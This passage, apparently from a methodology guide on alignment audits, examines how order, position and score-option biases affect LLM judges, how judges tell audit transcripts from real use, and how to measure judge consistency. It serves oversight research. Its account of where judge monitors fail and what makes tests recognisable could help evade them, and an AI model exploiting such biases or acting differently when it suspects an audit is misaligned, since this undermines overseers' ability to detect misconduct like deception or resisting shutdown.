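By this measure, the swap changed 37 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21 for GPT-4o, and between 1 and 6 for five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Position bias on ordinary chat answers is therefore now small in good judges but still large in some cheap ones. Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. One of these, Tev1 4B, repeated every verdict when it received the same prompt again, but the swap changed 24 verdicts in 100 even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore the order.

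The direction of the bias varies too. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o favoured the first answer. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts on 908 comparisons of news summaries when the order was swapped. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them, and whichever came first in only one. An auditor therefore can't correct for position by subtracting a standard amount.

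Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how position bias affects comparisons between whole systems. Four judges compared 12 systems' answers to 24 questions with GPT-4o-mini's, seeing each pair in both orders. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was smaller, at 7.0 points, and only about 16% of the papers Anand audited controlled the order.

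Systems gained an average of 8.6 points from coming first, but the gain varied widely, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points across systems and a maximum of 25. Some of this spread is probably sampling noise, given so few questions, but it would be unwise to assume that the bias cancels when comparing two systems that both came first.

### Telling an audit from real use

The best evidence on audit transcripts comes from a realism metric. Auditors want their transcripts to look like real use, to limit evaluation awareness. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) showed a judge pairs of one audit transcript and one real conversation and asked which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit transcript. Giving the Petri auditor real system prompts, tool definitions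 and codebases raised this rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

Menon, a researcher in the SPAR mentoring programme, tested for an order effect by having two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, compare ten Petri transcripts with ten real conversations, three times in each order. Both judges tended to favour whichever came second. The Petri transcripts' win rate was 30 to 43 points higher in second place than in first with Sonnet 4.5, and 7 to 9 points higher with Opus 4.5. Both judges reasoned before answering, so reasoning doesn't reliably remove the effect. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that one transcript "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, but that it "reflects a genuine research implementation" when it came second.

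For Sonnet 4.5, which Kissane and colleagues also used as their main judge, the order effect is larger than the 28-point gain from the real resources. The gain is probably still genuine, because two other measures of realism also improved. But a single win rate is hard to interpret without knowing which transcript came first. Menon's test used only 20 transcripts, and the bias might be larger or smaller for a judge that compares misconduct instead of realism.

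The output format may contribute to the bias. The prompt asks the judge to list the transcripts from least to most realistic, so a judge that copies the order it saw them in will rank the second as more realistic. An auditor could check this by asking for the list from most to least realistic.

### Several transcripts in one prompt

*Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) found a similar pattern when judges ranked several pieces of writing at once, shown in random order. Qwen 72B ranked the first piece lowest in up to 72.5% of cases, and Llama 70B in up to 38.9%. Judges had to list the lowest-ranked piece first, so copying the input order would again produce this result. Copying can't be the whole explanation, though, since in one setting Qwen 72B ranked the first piece lowest only 4% of the time.

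No published study seems to have tested this effect on audit transcripts. Kissane and colleagues asked a judge to find one audit transcript among many real conversations, but they dropped the method for reasons unrelated to order. The prompts were expensive and sometimes too long for the model. The judge also appeared to pick the audit transcript because it differed from the rest, for instance by being much longer. Shuffling the transcripts would not fix that, because the judge could still compare their lengths.

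### The order of dimensions and score options

A judge that reads only one transcript can still show order effects. When it scores several of Petri's 38 dimensions in one answer, each score can influence the ones after it. A high score for deception might raise a later score for sabotage. Human raters show a similar halo effect, where their impression of one quality affects their ratings of others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives this as a reason to judge criteria one at a time.

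In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight models score stories on six criteria and news summaries on four, and rotated the order of the criteria. In 58 of 60 combinations of judge, dataset and criterion, the score depended significantly on the criterion's position in the list. The gap between a criterion's highest- and lowest-scoring positions averaged between 0.21 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset. The largest gap was 0.80 points, which is proportionally equivalent to 1.8 points on a scale from 1 to 10, enough to raise a score of 6 past a threshold of 7.

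These judges returned only scores, whereas Petri's judge also writes justifications, which could weaken or strengthen the effect. Nobody seems to have published a test of dimension order on audit transcripts, where the list of dimensions may be several times longer.

The order of the score options can matter as well. When a rubric describes each score, Xu and colleagues treat it as a multiple-choice question, in which a judge may prefer options in certain positions. To separate this preference from the scores, they rotated five options through ten orders, so that every score appeared twice in every position. An unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On the news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B instead favored the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B chose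 every position close to 20% of the time.

Most prompts list the options from lowest to highest, so a judge that prefers the last option gives higher scores. In an audit, such a judge would look strict, and its elicitation rate would be too high. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 and instructing the judge to ignore the order each made almost no difference to the bias. Adding a worked example for each end of the scale reduced it by about a third. Gemma-3-27B's bias roughly doubled when the number of options rose from five to nine. Here too there seems to be no test on audit transcripts, and the bias might differ with a prompt that gives only a range, such as 1 to 10.

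### Where the evidence falls in a long transcript

An audit's result may depend on one tool call in a conversation of many thousands of words. A judge might give that call more weight if it comes near the end than if it comes in the middle, surrounded by other material. It's unclear how large this effect is for current judges reading audit transcripts, and auditors shouldn't assume it is zero.

Truncating a long transcript can also remove evidence entirely if it comes near the end. Menon cut audit transcripts off at 75,000 characters, then checked by hand that key events such as the shutdown alert were still there. Without such a check, a judge could give a low score very consistently because the misconduct had been cut from the transcript.

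Shuffling a conversation changes its meaning, so it doesn't work as a test of order effects. An agent that admits a failed test before the user relies on the code has behaved differently from one that admits it afterwards. An auditor can instead build test transcripts that contain the same incident at an early, middle or late point, keep everything else as similar as possible, and compare the scores.

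### Balancing, randomising and separate calls

For the other kinds of order, the auditor can balance the orders, so that each item appears equally often in each position, or draw a random order for every judgment. Suppose a judge would give an agent 6 for concealment, on average, if it scored that dimension alone. Listing the dimension first adds a point and listing it last takes a point away. With $o$ equal to $+1$ for first and $-1$ for last, and $\delta$ for the size of the effect, the score is

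$$X = \mu + \delta o + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu = 6$ and $\delta = 1$, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2 = 0.8$, as in the first section's example. The auditor can afford four judgments:

| Place of the dimension in the four judgments | Expected average | Variance of one score | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always first | 7 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| First or last at random each time | 6 | 1.8 | 0.45 |
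| First twice and last twice | 6 | 0.8 within each order | 0.20 |

With a fixed order, the average score converges to 7, and the extra point can't be detected from the scores alone. Randomising the order gives the right average, but the bias adds $\delta^2 = 1$ to the variance of 0.8. Balancing the order also gives the right average, without the added variance, because the effects of the two positions cancel exactly.

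The order effects cancel only because they are equal in size and opposite in direction. If listing the dimension last lowered the score by 0.4 instead of 1, both balancing and randomising would give a long-run average of 6.3. The effects of the two orders might also fail to cancel in pairwise comparisons, where the presence of a second item can change the judgment in other ways.

In one case in Menon's data, separate ratings and direct comparisons disagreed even after the order was balanced. When the judges rated each transcript alone for realism, no audit transcript had a higher average than any real conversation, which implies a win rate of 0%. In direct comparisons with balanced orders, the audit transcripts won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 and 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5. The separate ratings were more accurate, since the audit transcripts were artificial. But separate ratings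 can also be wrong. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real coding sessions as tests.

Researchers also differ in how they score a pair when the judge's preference changes with the order. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) counts a win only if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders. This keeps position bias from creating wins, but it leaves close calls undecided, and some of the changes will be ordinary noise. Averaging the two verdicts keeps every pair and gives each answer half a win when the verdicts differ.

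Separate calls remove some order effects entirely. Scoring one transcript per call prevents the judge from favouring the second of two, and scoring one dimension per call prevents earlier dimensions from influencing later ones. This requires more calls, but *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that repeated calls also agreed better with this approach in seven of eight settings. Separate calls don't remove effects from the order of score options or the position of the evidence.

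Randomising is easier than balancing when the list is long. A full rotation of 38 dimensions would take 38 judgments per transcript. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) instead ran each judgment three times and shuffled the four rubric dimensions on every run. Xu and colleagues found that, with ten judgments per item, random orders of the score options matched human ratings about as well as perfectly balanced ones. With only two judgments, balancing is safer, because if there are two possible orders, a random draw will give the same one twice half the time.

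Xu and colleagues also compared varying the order with repeating the same order. Averaging scores over ten balanced orders improved the correlation with human ratings. Three orders gave 70% of this improvement and five gave 87%, but ten repeats of one order gave only 8%. The judges ran at temperature zero, so there was little noise for repeats to average out. Repeats would have helped more at a higher temperature.

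An auditor who already plans several repeats can vary the order between them at no extra cost. The auditor should record the order with each score, then estimate its effect from the gap between the average scores in two orders. Repeating at least one order also shows how much scores vary when the order stays the same, the comparison Lukassen and colleagues used to separate bias from chance.

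## How is agreement between repeated scores calculated?

An auditor can describe the agreement between repeated scores in score points, as the share of matching verdicts, or with a coefficient that usually lies between 0 and 1. Coefficients are useful for comparing judges, but they are easy to misread because they depend on the transcripts as well as the judge.

### Points, pairs and flips

For one transcript, the standard deviation of the repeated scores is usually enough. In the example of the agent that hid a failed test, the scores were 6, 7, 7, 5 and 7, and their standard deviation was about 0.9. For a whole set, the auditor averages the transcripts' variances and takes the square root. The result is the standard error of measurement (SEM), the typical size of the noise in a single score. Averaging the standard deviations instead gives too low a figure when some transcripts are noisier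 than others. For two transcripts with standard deviations of 0 and 2, the average is 1 but the SEM is 1.4.

The SEM helps show which score gaps are worth taking seriously. Noise affects both scores in a comparison, so the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$ times the SEM. With an SEM of 0.9, that is about 1.3 points, so a two-point gap between two transcripts could easily be noise.

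Exact agreement is the share of pairs of repeats that match. Five scores make ten pairs, and in the example only the three 7s match one another, so exact agreement is 3 in 10. If the auditor cares only whether each score reaches a threshold of 7, the two lower scores also match, and agreement is 4 in 10. Both shares are easy to understand, but exact agreement treats a 7 and an 8 as the same size of disagreement as a 1 and a 10.

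The flip rate is the share of repeats that differ from the most common verdict, here two in five. It is too low on average when there are few repeats, because whichever verdict happens to lead counts as the most common. If two verdicts are equally likely on a transcript, the flip rate averages 25% with three repeats, 31% with five and 44% with 50. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used 50 trials per question and notes that most earlier work used five or fewer, so flip rates from different studies may not be comparable. The share of mismatched pairs doesn't have this bias and averages 50% on such a transcript for any number of repeats.

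### Krippendorff's alpha, step by step

Klaus Krippendorff, a communication researcher, developed his alpha for content analysis, in which several people classify or rate the same articles or broadcasts. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, used it to measure a judge's agreement with itself, with three runs of one judge in place of three people. As Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it, the coefficient is

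$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, the average squared difference between scores of the same transcript. $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, the average squared difference between any two scores in the pool, regardless of transcript. Alpha is 1 when all the repeated scores match and 0 when the scores have no relation to the transcripts. It is negative when repeated scores of the same transcript differ more than scores taken at random.

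Suppose a judge scores four transcripts in two runs:

| Transcript | Run 1 | Run 2 | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 7 | 4 |

The squared differences average $5/4 = 1.25$, which is $D_o$. To get $D_e$, the auditor pools all eight scores. These form 28 pairs, whose squared differences add up to 511, so $D_e = 511/28 = 18.25$. Alpha is $1 - 1.25/18.25$, or 0.93.

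Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, show that this equals one minus the ratio of the variance within transcripts to the variance of all the scores. Each disagreement is twice the corresponding variance, so halving them gives variances of 0.625 within transcripts and 9.125 for all the scores. The SEM for these four transcripts is the square root of 0.625, or 0.79.

Squared differences suit scores whose points are equally far apart. Krippendorff allows other distances, and the choice can change the result a great deal:

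| Distance | Squared distance between two scores | $D_o$ | $D_e$ | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0 if they match, otherwise 1 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| Ordinal | The square of the number of ranks between them | 0.50 | 11.71 | 0.96 |
| Interval | The square of the number of points between them | 1.25 | 18.25 | 0.93 |

The formula for the ordinal distance between scores $c$ and $k$ is

$$\delta^2_{ck} = \left(\sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c + n_k}{2}\right)^2$$

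where $n_g$ is the number of times score $g$ occurs in the pool. Here the judge never gave a 6, so a 5 and a 7 are neighbours and lie one rank apart, just like a 2 and a 3. That is why the ordinal alpha is higher than the interval one, even though run 2 scored transcript D two points higher.

The nominal distance suits pass/fail verdicts. For scores from 1 to 10, the interval distance is probably best if the audit publishes mean scores, since a mean already treats the points as equally spaced. Using the nominal distance on graded scores makes a judge look less reliable than it is. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), in which three people graded a chatbot's answers from 0 to 2, reports this effect for Fleiss' kappa, a coefficient that agrees closely with nominal alpha. Kappa was lower than ordinal alpha because the raters often split between a 1 and a 2, and kappa gives no credit for adjacent scores.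 In a worked example from Hayes and Krippendorff's *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (2007), the same ratings give an alpha of 0.48 with the nominal distance and 0.76 with the ordinal one, so an alpha is hard to interpret unless its distance function is reported with it.

Judges sometimes fail to return a usable score. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models comply with norms of research integrity, GPT-5.5 gave a valid judgment on 99.5% of 21,600 responses and Claude Opus 4.7 on 95.5%. Alpha can still use the incomplete data. For a transcript with $m$ scores, each ordered pair of scores gets a weight of $1/(m-1)$, so that each score counts once. A transcript with only one score has no pairs and is excluded.

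Suppose a third run gives transcript B a 2 and C an 8, but returns nothing usable for A and D. B's scores are now 2, 3 and 2. Their squared differences sum to 4 over the ordered pairs, which a weight of one half reduces to 2. D still contributes 8, because its one pair adds 4 in each order. The total is 10 over ten scores, so $D_o$ is 1.0. With $D_e$ at 18.33, alpha is 0.95. The calculation can't correct for which scores are missing, so if the judge tends to fail on the most difficult transcripts, alpha will mostly describe the easier ones.

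### The spread of the transcripts

If we keep only transcripts A and B, with scores of (1, 1) and (2, 3), the average disagreement falls from 1.25 to 0.5 and the SEM falls from 0.79 to 0.5 points. Yet alpha falls from 0.93 to 0.73, because the expected disagreement has dropped from 18.25 to 1.83. The judge is less noisy on these two transcripts, but they are also much more alike, so the noise is larger compared with the differences between them.

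With many transcripts, interval alpha approaches

$$\alpha \approx \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the transcripts' expected scores and $\sigma^2$ is the judge's noise variance. Take a judge whose noise variance is always 0.8. On transcripts with a variance of 7.2, which cover much of the ten-point scale, its alpha is 0.90. On transcripts with a variance of 0.8 it is 0.50, and with a variance of 0.2 it is 0.20.

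When an audited model behaves well, nearly all of its transcripts may deserve a 1 or a 2. The judge's alpha on them can then be low even if its scores rarely change by more than a point between runs. Alpha can be high when researchers test a judge only on flagrant misconduct and obviously innocent conversations, but this is weak evidence of how well the judge would separate the milder cases found in a real audit.

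A low alpha on similar transcripts isn't wrong. It correctly indicates that a single score is a poor guide to which of them is worse. The mistake is to read it as a sign that the judge has become noisier. Publishing the SEM next to the coefficient prevents this, and readers can often work it out for themselves. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the formula, in which $\sigma_X$ is the standard deviation of all the scores and $\rho$ the reliability coefficient:

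$$\text{SEM} = \sigma_X\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

### When the behaviour is rare

Serious misconduct is often rare in audits, which produces an awkward combination of high agreement and a low coefficient. Suppose a judge reads 100 transcripts twice. It flags one of them both times, four of them once and 95 never. It repeats its verdict on 96% of the transcripts. The pool holds 200 verdicts, six of which are flags, so two verdicts drawn at random would differ 5.8% of the time. Nominal alpha is therefore

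$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{0.040}{0.0585} = 0.32$$

Cohen's kappa, an older coefficient for two raters, gives nearly the same answer. Its formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of verdicts that match and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each run flags a transcript. If each run flagged three transcripts, $p_e$ is 0.942 and kappa is 0.31.

Critics have treated the combination of high agreement and a low coefficient as a defect since at least 1990, when the medical researchers Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described it as a paradox. In the critics' view, a judge that repeats its verdict on 96 of 100 transcripts is consistent, and a coefficient of 0.3 understates that consistency. Some prefer coefficients that assume less agreement by chance. Bennett's S assumes that two verdicts match half the time by chance, and comes to 0.92 here.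 AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed, puts chance agreement at 6% and comes to 0.96.

Artstein and Poesio argue that the low value is justified. A reliable judge must distinguish the categories, and when one category is very common, indiscriminate verdicts will also match most of the time. If a judge flagged 3% of transcripts at random, two runs would agree on 94% of them. Artstein and Poesio also show that when flags are rare, kappa is roughly the chance that a transcript flagged in one run is flagged in the other. In the earlier example, that chance is one in three. Hayes and Krippendorff object specifically to S because categories that raters hardly ever use inflate it.

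The warning seems right if the auditor wants to know which transcripts contain misconduct, because another run would produce a largely different list. It is too pessimistic for the elicitation rate, which could be 3% in both runs. The critics also have a point that an alpha of 0.32 is not very informative on its own, since it rests on only five transcripts. If the judge had flagged one of the four split transcripts a second time, alpha would be 0.56. If it had missed the one transcript it flagged in both runs on either run, alpha would be −0.02. Auditors should therefore publish the number of transcripts flagged twice, once and never (1, 4 and 95) along with any coefficient.

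The same raw agreement can give a much higher kappa when the verdicts are more evenly spread across categories. The two judges in *SciIntBench* agreed on 96.3% of responses, almost the same as in the example above, but their kappa was 0.942. These figures imply chance agreement of about 36%.

### Intraclass correlations

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of score variance that comes from real differences between transcripts. It has several versions, usually named as in a 1979 article by Patrick Shrout and Joseph Fleiss. Shrout and Fleiss first divide the variance into three components: $\sigma_t^2$ for differences between transcripts, $\sigma_c^2$ for a general shift from one run to another, and $\sigma_e^2$ for the remaining variance.

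To estimate the components, the auditor calculates three mean squares. With $n$ transcripts and $k$ runs, $MS_t$ is $k$ times the variance of the transcripts' average scores, $MS_c$ is $n$ times the variance of the runs' average scores, and $MS_e$ is the average squared remainder after subtracting both effects, allowing for degrees of freedom. Then

$$\sigma_e^2 = MS_e, \qquad \sigma_c^2 = \frac{MS_c - MS_e}{n}, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \frac{MS_t - MS_e}{k}$$

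For transcripts A to D, the mean squares are 20.46, 1.13 and 0.46. This gives a transcript component of 10.0, a run component of 0.17 and a remainder of 0.46. The four common versions of the ICC combine them differently:

| Version | Formula | Value for A to D | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(2,1) | $\sigma_t^2/(\sigma_t^2+\sigma_c^2+\sigma_e^2)$ | 0.94 | One score, when its level matters |
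| ICC(3,1) | $\sigma_t^2/(\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2)$ | 0.96 | One score, when a general shift doesn't matter |
| ICC(2,k) | $\sigma_t^2/(\sigma_t^2+(\sigma_c^2+\sigma_e^2)/k)$ | 0.97 | The average of $k$ scores, when its level matters |
| ICC(3,k) | $\sigma_t^2/(\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2/k)$ | 0.98 | The average of $k$ scores, when a general shift doesn't matter |

The values are close together because the two runs gave similar scores overall. Suppose instead that run 2 had scored every transcript two points higher than run 1, giving (1, 3), (2, 4), (8, 10) and (5, 7). ICC(3,1) would be 1.00, because the differences between transcripts are the same in both runs. ICC(2,1) would be 0.83 and interval alpha 0.79. At a threshold of 7, the elicitation rate would rise from 25% to 50%.

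For an audit that publishes mean scores or elicitation rates, ICC(2,1) is therefore the safer choice. ICC(3,1) fits when the same fixed judge scores every model under comparison and only the differences matter. However, if runs took place weeks apart, a change in the hosted model could raise every score by the same amount without lowering ICC(3,1). *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports an ICC(3,1) of 0.977 for one judge's three runs, and that 94% of the items got identical scores in all three. The identical scores rule out a general shift between runs, which the ICC(3,1) alone could not do.

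If the repeats are interchangeable, the auditor can drop the run component and use the one-way version, ICC(1,1). The one-way version is also appropriate when different raters score different items. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) used ICC(3,k) for a rotating design, in which a different group of human evaluators scored each excerpt. This is questionable because ICC(3,k) removes differences in the evaluators' leniency by assuming that the same evaluators scored every excerpt.

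The averaged versions cause more trouble in practice. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters assessed how models responded to a deluded user over time. For one outcome, interpretation, the same ratings gave an alpha of 0.49, an ICC(2,1) of 0.51 and an ICC(2,k) of 0.81. The 0.81 is correct for the average of four raters, but it would be badly misleading for a study that then used one rater per item. An auditor who tests a judge with five repeats and then runs the audit with one should report the single-score version.

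### How the coefficients relate

Interval alpha and ICC(1,1) converge as the number of transcripts grows. They are 0.93 and 0.94 for transcripts A to D, and differ only because the sample is small. Alpha is more convenient when scores are missing or the data are verdicts, but the ICC's components show whether disagreement comes from a general shift or from scattered noise. Alpha combines the two, which *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* lists as a drawback. An average squared difference of 4 lowers alpha by about the same amount whether run 2 added two points to every score or moved some scores up and others down.

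Unlike alpha, Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from each run's own frequencies, so when one run flags more transcripts than another, some of the resulting disagreement becomes part of the chance baseline. Hayes and Krippendorff reject kappa for this reason. Artstein and Poesio say kappa captures the extra trust we should place in shared recommendations from two stock analysts, an optimist and a pessimist, who seldom agree. But they also prefer a single common baseline for measuring whether a procedure is reproducible. That seems right for repeated runs of one judge, where no run is inherently more optimistic than another. The choice rarely matters much in practice. If one run in the rare-behaviour example had flagged one transcript and the other five, alpha would stay at 0.32 and kappa would rise from 0.31 to 0.32.

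Agreement between graded scores can be measured with weighted kappa, which penalises larger gaps more heavily. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that with quadratic weights, kappa estimates the intraclass correlation, so switching between the two measures should not change an audit's conclusions.

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, propose McDonald's omega instead. They had judges pick the best of five answers to each of 55 questions, and repeated every judgment 100 times with only the random seed changing. Omega treats the repeats as the items of a test that all measure one underlying judgment:

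$$\omega = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2 + \sum_i \theta_{ii} + 2\sum_{i<j}\theta_{ij}}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is how strongly repeat $i$ reflects the underlying judgment, $\theta_{ii}$ is the variance of its error, and $\theta_{ij}$ is the covariance between the errors of two repeats. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty assume the covariances are zero because the model generates each judgment independently.

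Their case for omega begins with a problem in the usual practice of comparing several judges once each. They calculated the percentage agreement among three judges separately for each of the 100 repeats, and it ranged from 0.17 to 1.00. Half of the values lay between 0.40 and 0.47, so most repeats varied less than the range suggests, but a single repeat could still give a very misleading figure. This is a good argument for repeating judgments but a weaker one for omega, because alpha or an ICC calculated over one judge's repeats would also measure the noise.

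Omega has two disadvantages for audits. First, it describes the sum of all the repeats, so it rises with their number. If a single judgment has a reliability of 0.30, omega for 100 repeats is 0.98, but an audit that judges each transcript once would still have a reliability of 0.30. Second, omega's main advantage over the better-known Cronbach's alpha (unrelated to Krippendorff's) is that it allows some items to reflect the underlying trait more strongly than others, and there is no reason to expect such differences between repeats that differ only in their seed. With equal $\lambda_i$ and equal error variances, omega reduces to Cronbach's alpha, which is the same as ICC(3,k). Omega could be more useful if each repeat used a different wording of the prompt, since some wordings may work better than others.

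Omega is based on a model for numerical scores, but the judges chose among answers labelled A to E in random order, so converting the labels to numbers would not give meaningful scores. Nominal alpha would suit such choices better.

### Where 0.667 and 0.80 come from

Many papers compare alpha with two cut-offs from Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, 0.667 and 0.80. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the higher one to Krippendorff's observation that correlations between two hand-coded variables "tend to be insignificant" when reliability is below 0.8. He allowed tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.80. Artstein and Poesio describe how computational linguists adopted both figures after an influential 1996 article by Jean Carletta. Krippendorff's original wording about 0.67 was very cautious, though, and he later called even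 0.80 "a pretty low standard".

Later work has applied these cutoffs less cautiously. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector uses of language models, calls values above 0.67 acceptable and those above 0.80 good. Its three judges' agreement on factual correctness was 0.68 for questions and answers and 0.55 for summaries, so only the first value was acceptable. With 200 samples, sampling error alone could put the true value for questions and answers on either side of 0.67.

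The biostatisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed another convention in 1977, under which any kappa between 0.6 and 0.8 counts as substantial agreement. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* uses both conventions for the same two judges and gets different verdicts, describing their alpha of 0.627 as just below the threshold and their weighted kappa of 0.651 as substantial agreement.

The cut-offs were also meant for agreement between different people. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff calls this replicability and ranks it as stronger evidence than stability, his term for a coder's agreement with their own earlier coding. An alpha of 0.85 across one judge's repeated scores is therefore weaker evidence than an alpha of 0.85 between independent judges.

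A cut-off also doesn't determine how much noise the scores contain. An alpha of 0.80 corresponds to a standard error of measurement (SEM) of 1.3 points if the standard deviation of all the scores is 3 points, but only 0.45 points if it is 1 point.

How much agreement an auditor needs depends on how the scores will be used, since noise matters far less for a mean over hundreds of transcripts than for a claim about one. Reidsma and Carletta likewise found that random errors in simulated labels did little damage to a classifier trained on them, even when kappa was low, because the errors contained no pattern for it to learn. But when the simulated coders overused one label, the classifier's measured performance could exceed its true performance even with kappa above 0.80. An auditor would learn more from examining how repeated scores disagree than from checking whether alpha reaches a particular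 value.

### Putting an interval around a coefficient

An alpha from 40 or 100 transcripts is only an estimate. The usual way to find its uncertainty is the bootstrap, which treats the sample as a stand-in for the wider population and draws new samples from it. Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024), in *K-Alpha Calculator*, describe a version that resamples whole items. For an audit, the steps would be:

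1. Draw as many transcripts as the original set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Keep all the scores of each transcript together.
2. Calculate alpha for the new set.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as a 95% interval.

In the rare-behaviour example, 37% of the new sets leave out the one transcript that the judge flagged both times, which makes alpha about zero or slightly negative. In other sets that transcript appears two or three times and alpha is high. The 95% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.80, so 100 transcripts with five relevant cases are hardly enough to distinguish a judge that flags at random from one that meets the conventional standard.

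Hayes and Krippendorff resample pairs of judgments instead of whole items. In their example, five people rated 40 newspaper articles and left some ratings out, which gave 239 pairs and an ordinal alpha of 0.76. After 10,000 resamples, the interval was 0.71 to 0.81. They also calculated a 1% probability that the true alpha is below 0.70 and a 95% probability that it is below 0.80. Comparing alpha with a chosen minimum is more useful than testing whether it differs from zero, since almost any working judge will do better than chance.

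Krippendorff later simplified the method. In *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha for coding predefined units* (2006, revised 2016), the resampling changes only the observed disagreement and keeps the expected disagreement fixed. The revision followed the discovery of an oddity in the earlier algorithm's results. Krippendorff says in *Krippendorff's alpha bootstrapping implementation* (2016) that the oddity arose when the data were very sparse.

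For audits, resampling whole transcripts seems better because pairs of scores from the same transcript are not independent. Alpha also depends heavily on the spread of scores across transcripts, which would differ in another sample. Keeping the expected disagreement fixed leaves out that uncertainty.

The bootstrap fails in some cases that auditors are likely to meet. If all repeated scores match, each resampled set has an alpha of 1 or an undefined alpha, and the interval shrinks to a point however few transcripts there are. If the judge gives every transcript the same score, observed and expected disagreement are both zero and alpha is undefined. Krippendorff also excludes data in which all values but one are identical, such as a single flag in 200 verdicts. In these cases the auditor can only publish the counts and, if possible, add transcripts more likely to show the behaviour.

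### Which measure to use

| The auditor's question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| How far might this transcript's score move if the judge read it again? | Standard deviation of its repeats |
| How noisy is a single score across the whole set? | SEM |
| How often would a verdict change? | Share of mismatched pairs, or the flip rate with many repeats |
| Are the differences between transcripts large compared with the noise? | Interval alpha or ICC(2,1), with the SEM |
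| Would another run keep the same gaps between transcripts, even if every score shifted? | ICC(3,1) |
| Would another run flag the same rare cases? | Nominal alpha with its interval, and the counts of transcripts flagged twice, once and never |
| How reliable is the average of several judgments? | ICC(2,k) with the number of judgments the audit really uses |

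## How consistent have judges been when tested?

In published tests, some judges have almost never changed their scores between runs, while others have matched their own earlier scores only moderately better than chance. Much of this range comes from the design of the tests, so a figure from one study can be a poor guide to how consistent the same judge would be in another.

### Audit transcripts

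Bloom's test, mentioned earlier, is the closest to an alignment audit. Gupta and colleagues had each judge score the same three suites of 50 stored transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most consistent judge, though the other Claude judges were also very consistent. GPT-5's scores varied much more, especially for self-preservation, where a model resists shutdown or replacement, and for reasoning unfaithfulness, where a model's stated reasoning misrepresents how it reached its answer.

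GPT-5's scores were noisier without extended reasoning than with it, but the researchers seem to have generated each suite twice, once with the evaluating model's reasoning on and once with it off, so the transcripts may have differed too.

GPT-5's scores also varied more on transcripts with higher average scores. This is partly arithmetic, because scores near the bottom of the scale have little room to vary. Five whole-number scores can average 1.2 only if four of them are 1 and the other is 2, which gives a standard deviation of 0.45. Five scores that average 5.2 could be 5, 5, 5, 5 and 6, with the same standard deviation, or 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9, with a standard deviation of 2.9. The pattern still matters for audits, because an elicitation rate depends on how consistently the judge scores transcripts near the threshold, and a threshold of 7 is well above the low end of the scale, where scores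 vary least.

Two details of the setup complicate the comparison between Claude and GPT-5. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions in response to mistakes by Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the instructions may have suited GPT-5 less well. They also added unique text to every prompt to stop the provider from reusing stored computations. The five prompts for each transcript therefore differed slightly, and part of GPT-5's variance could be a reaction to these differences. The Claude judges' consistency is more impressive because their prompts varied in the same way.

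### How much the items differ

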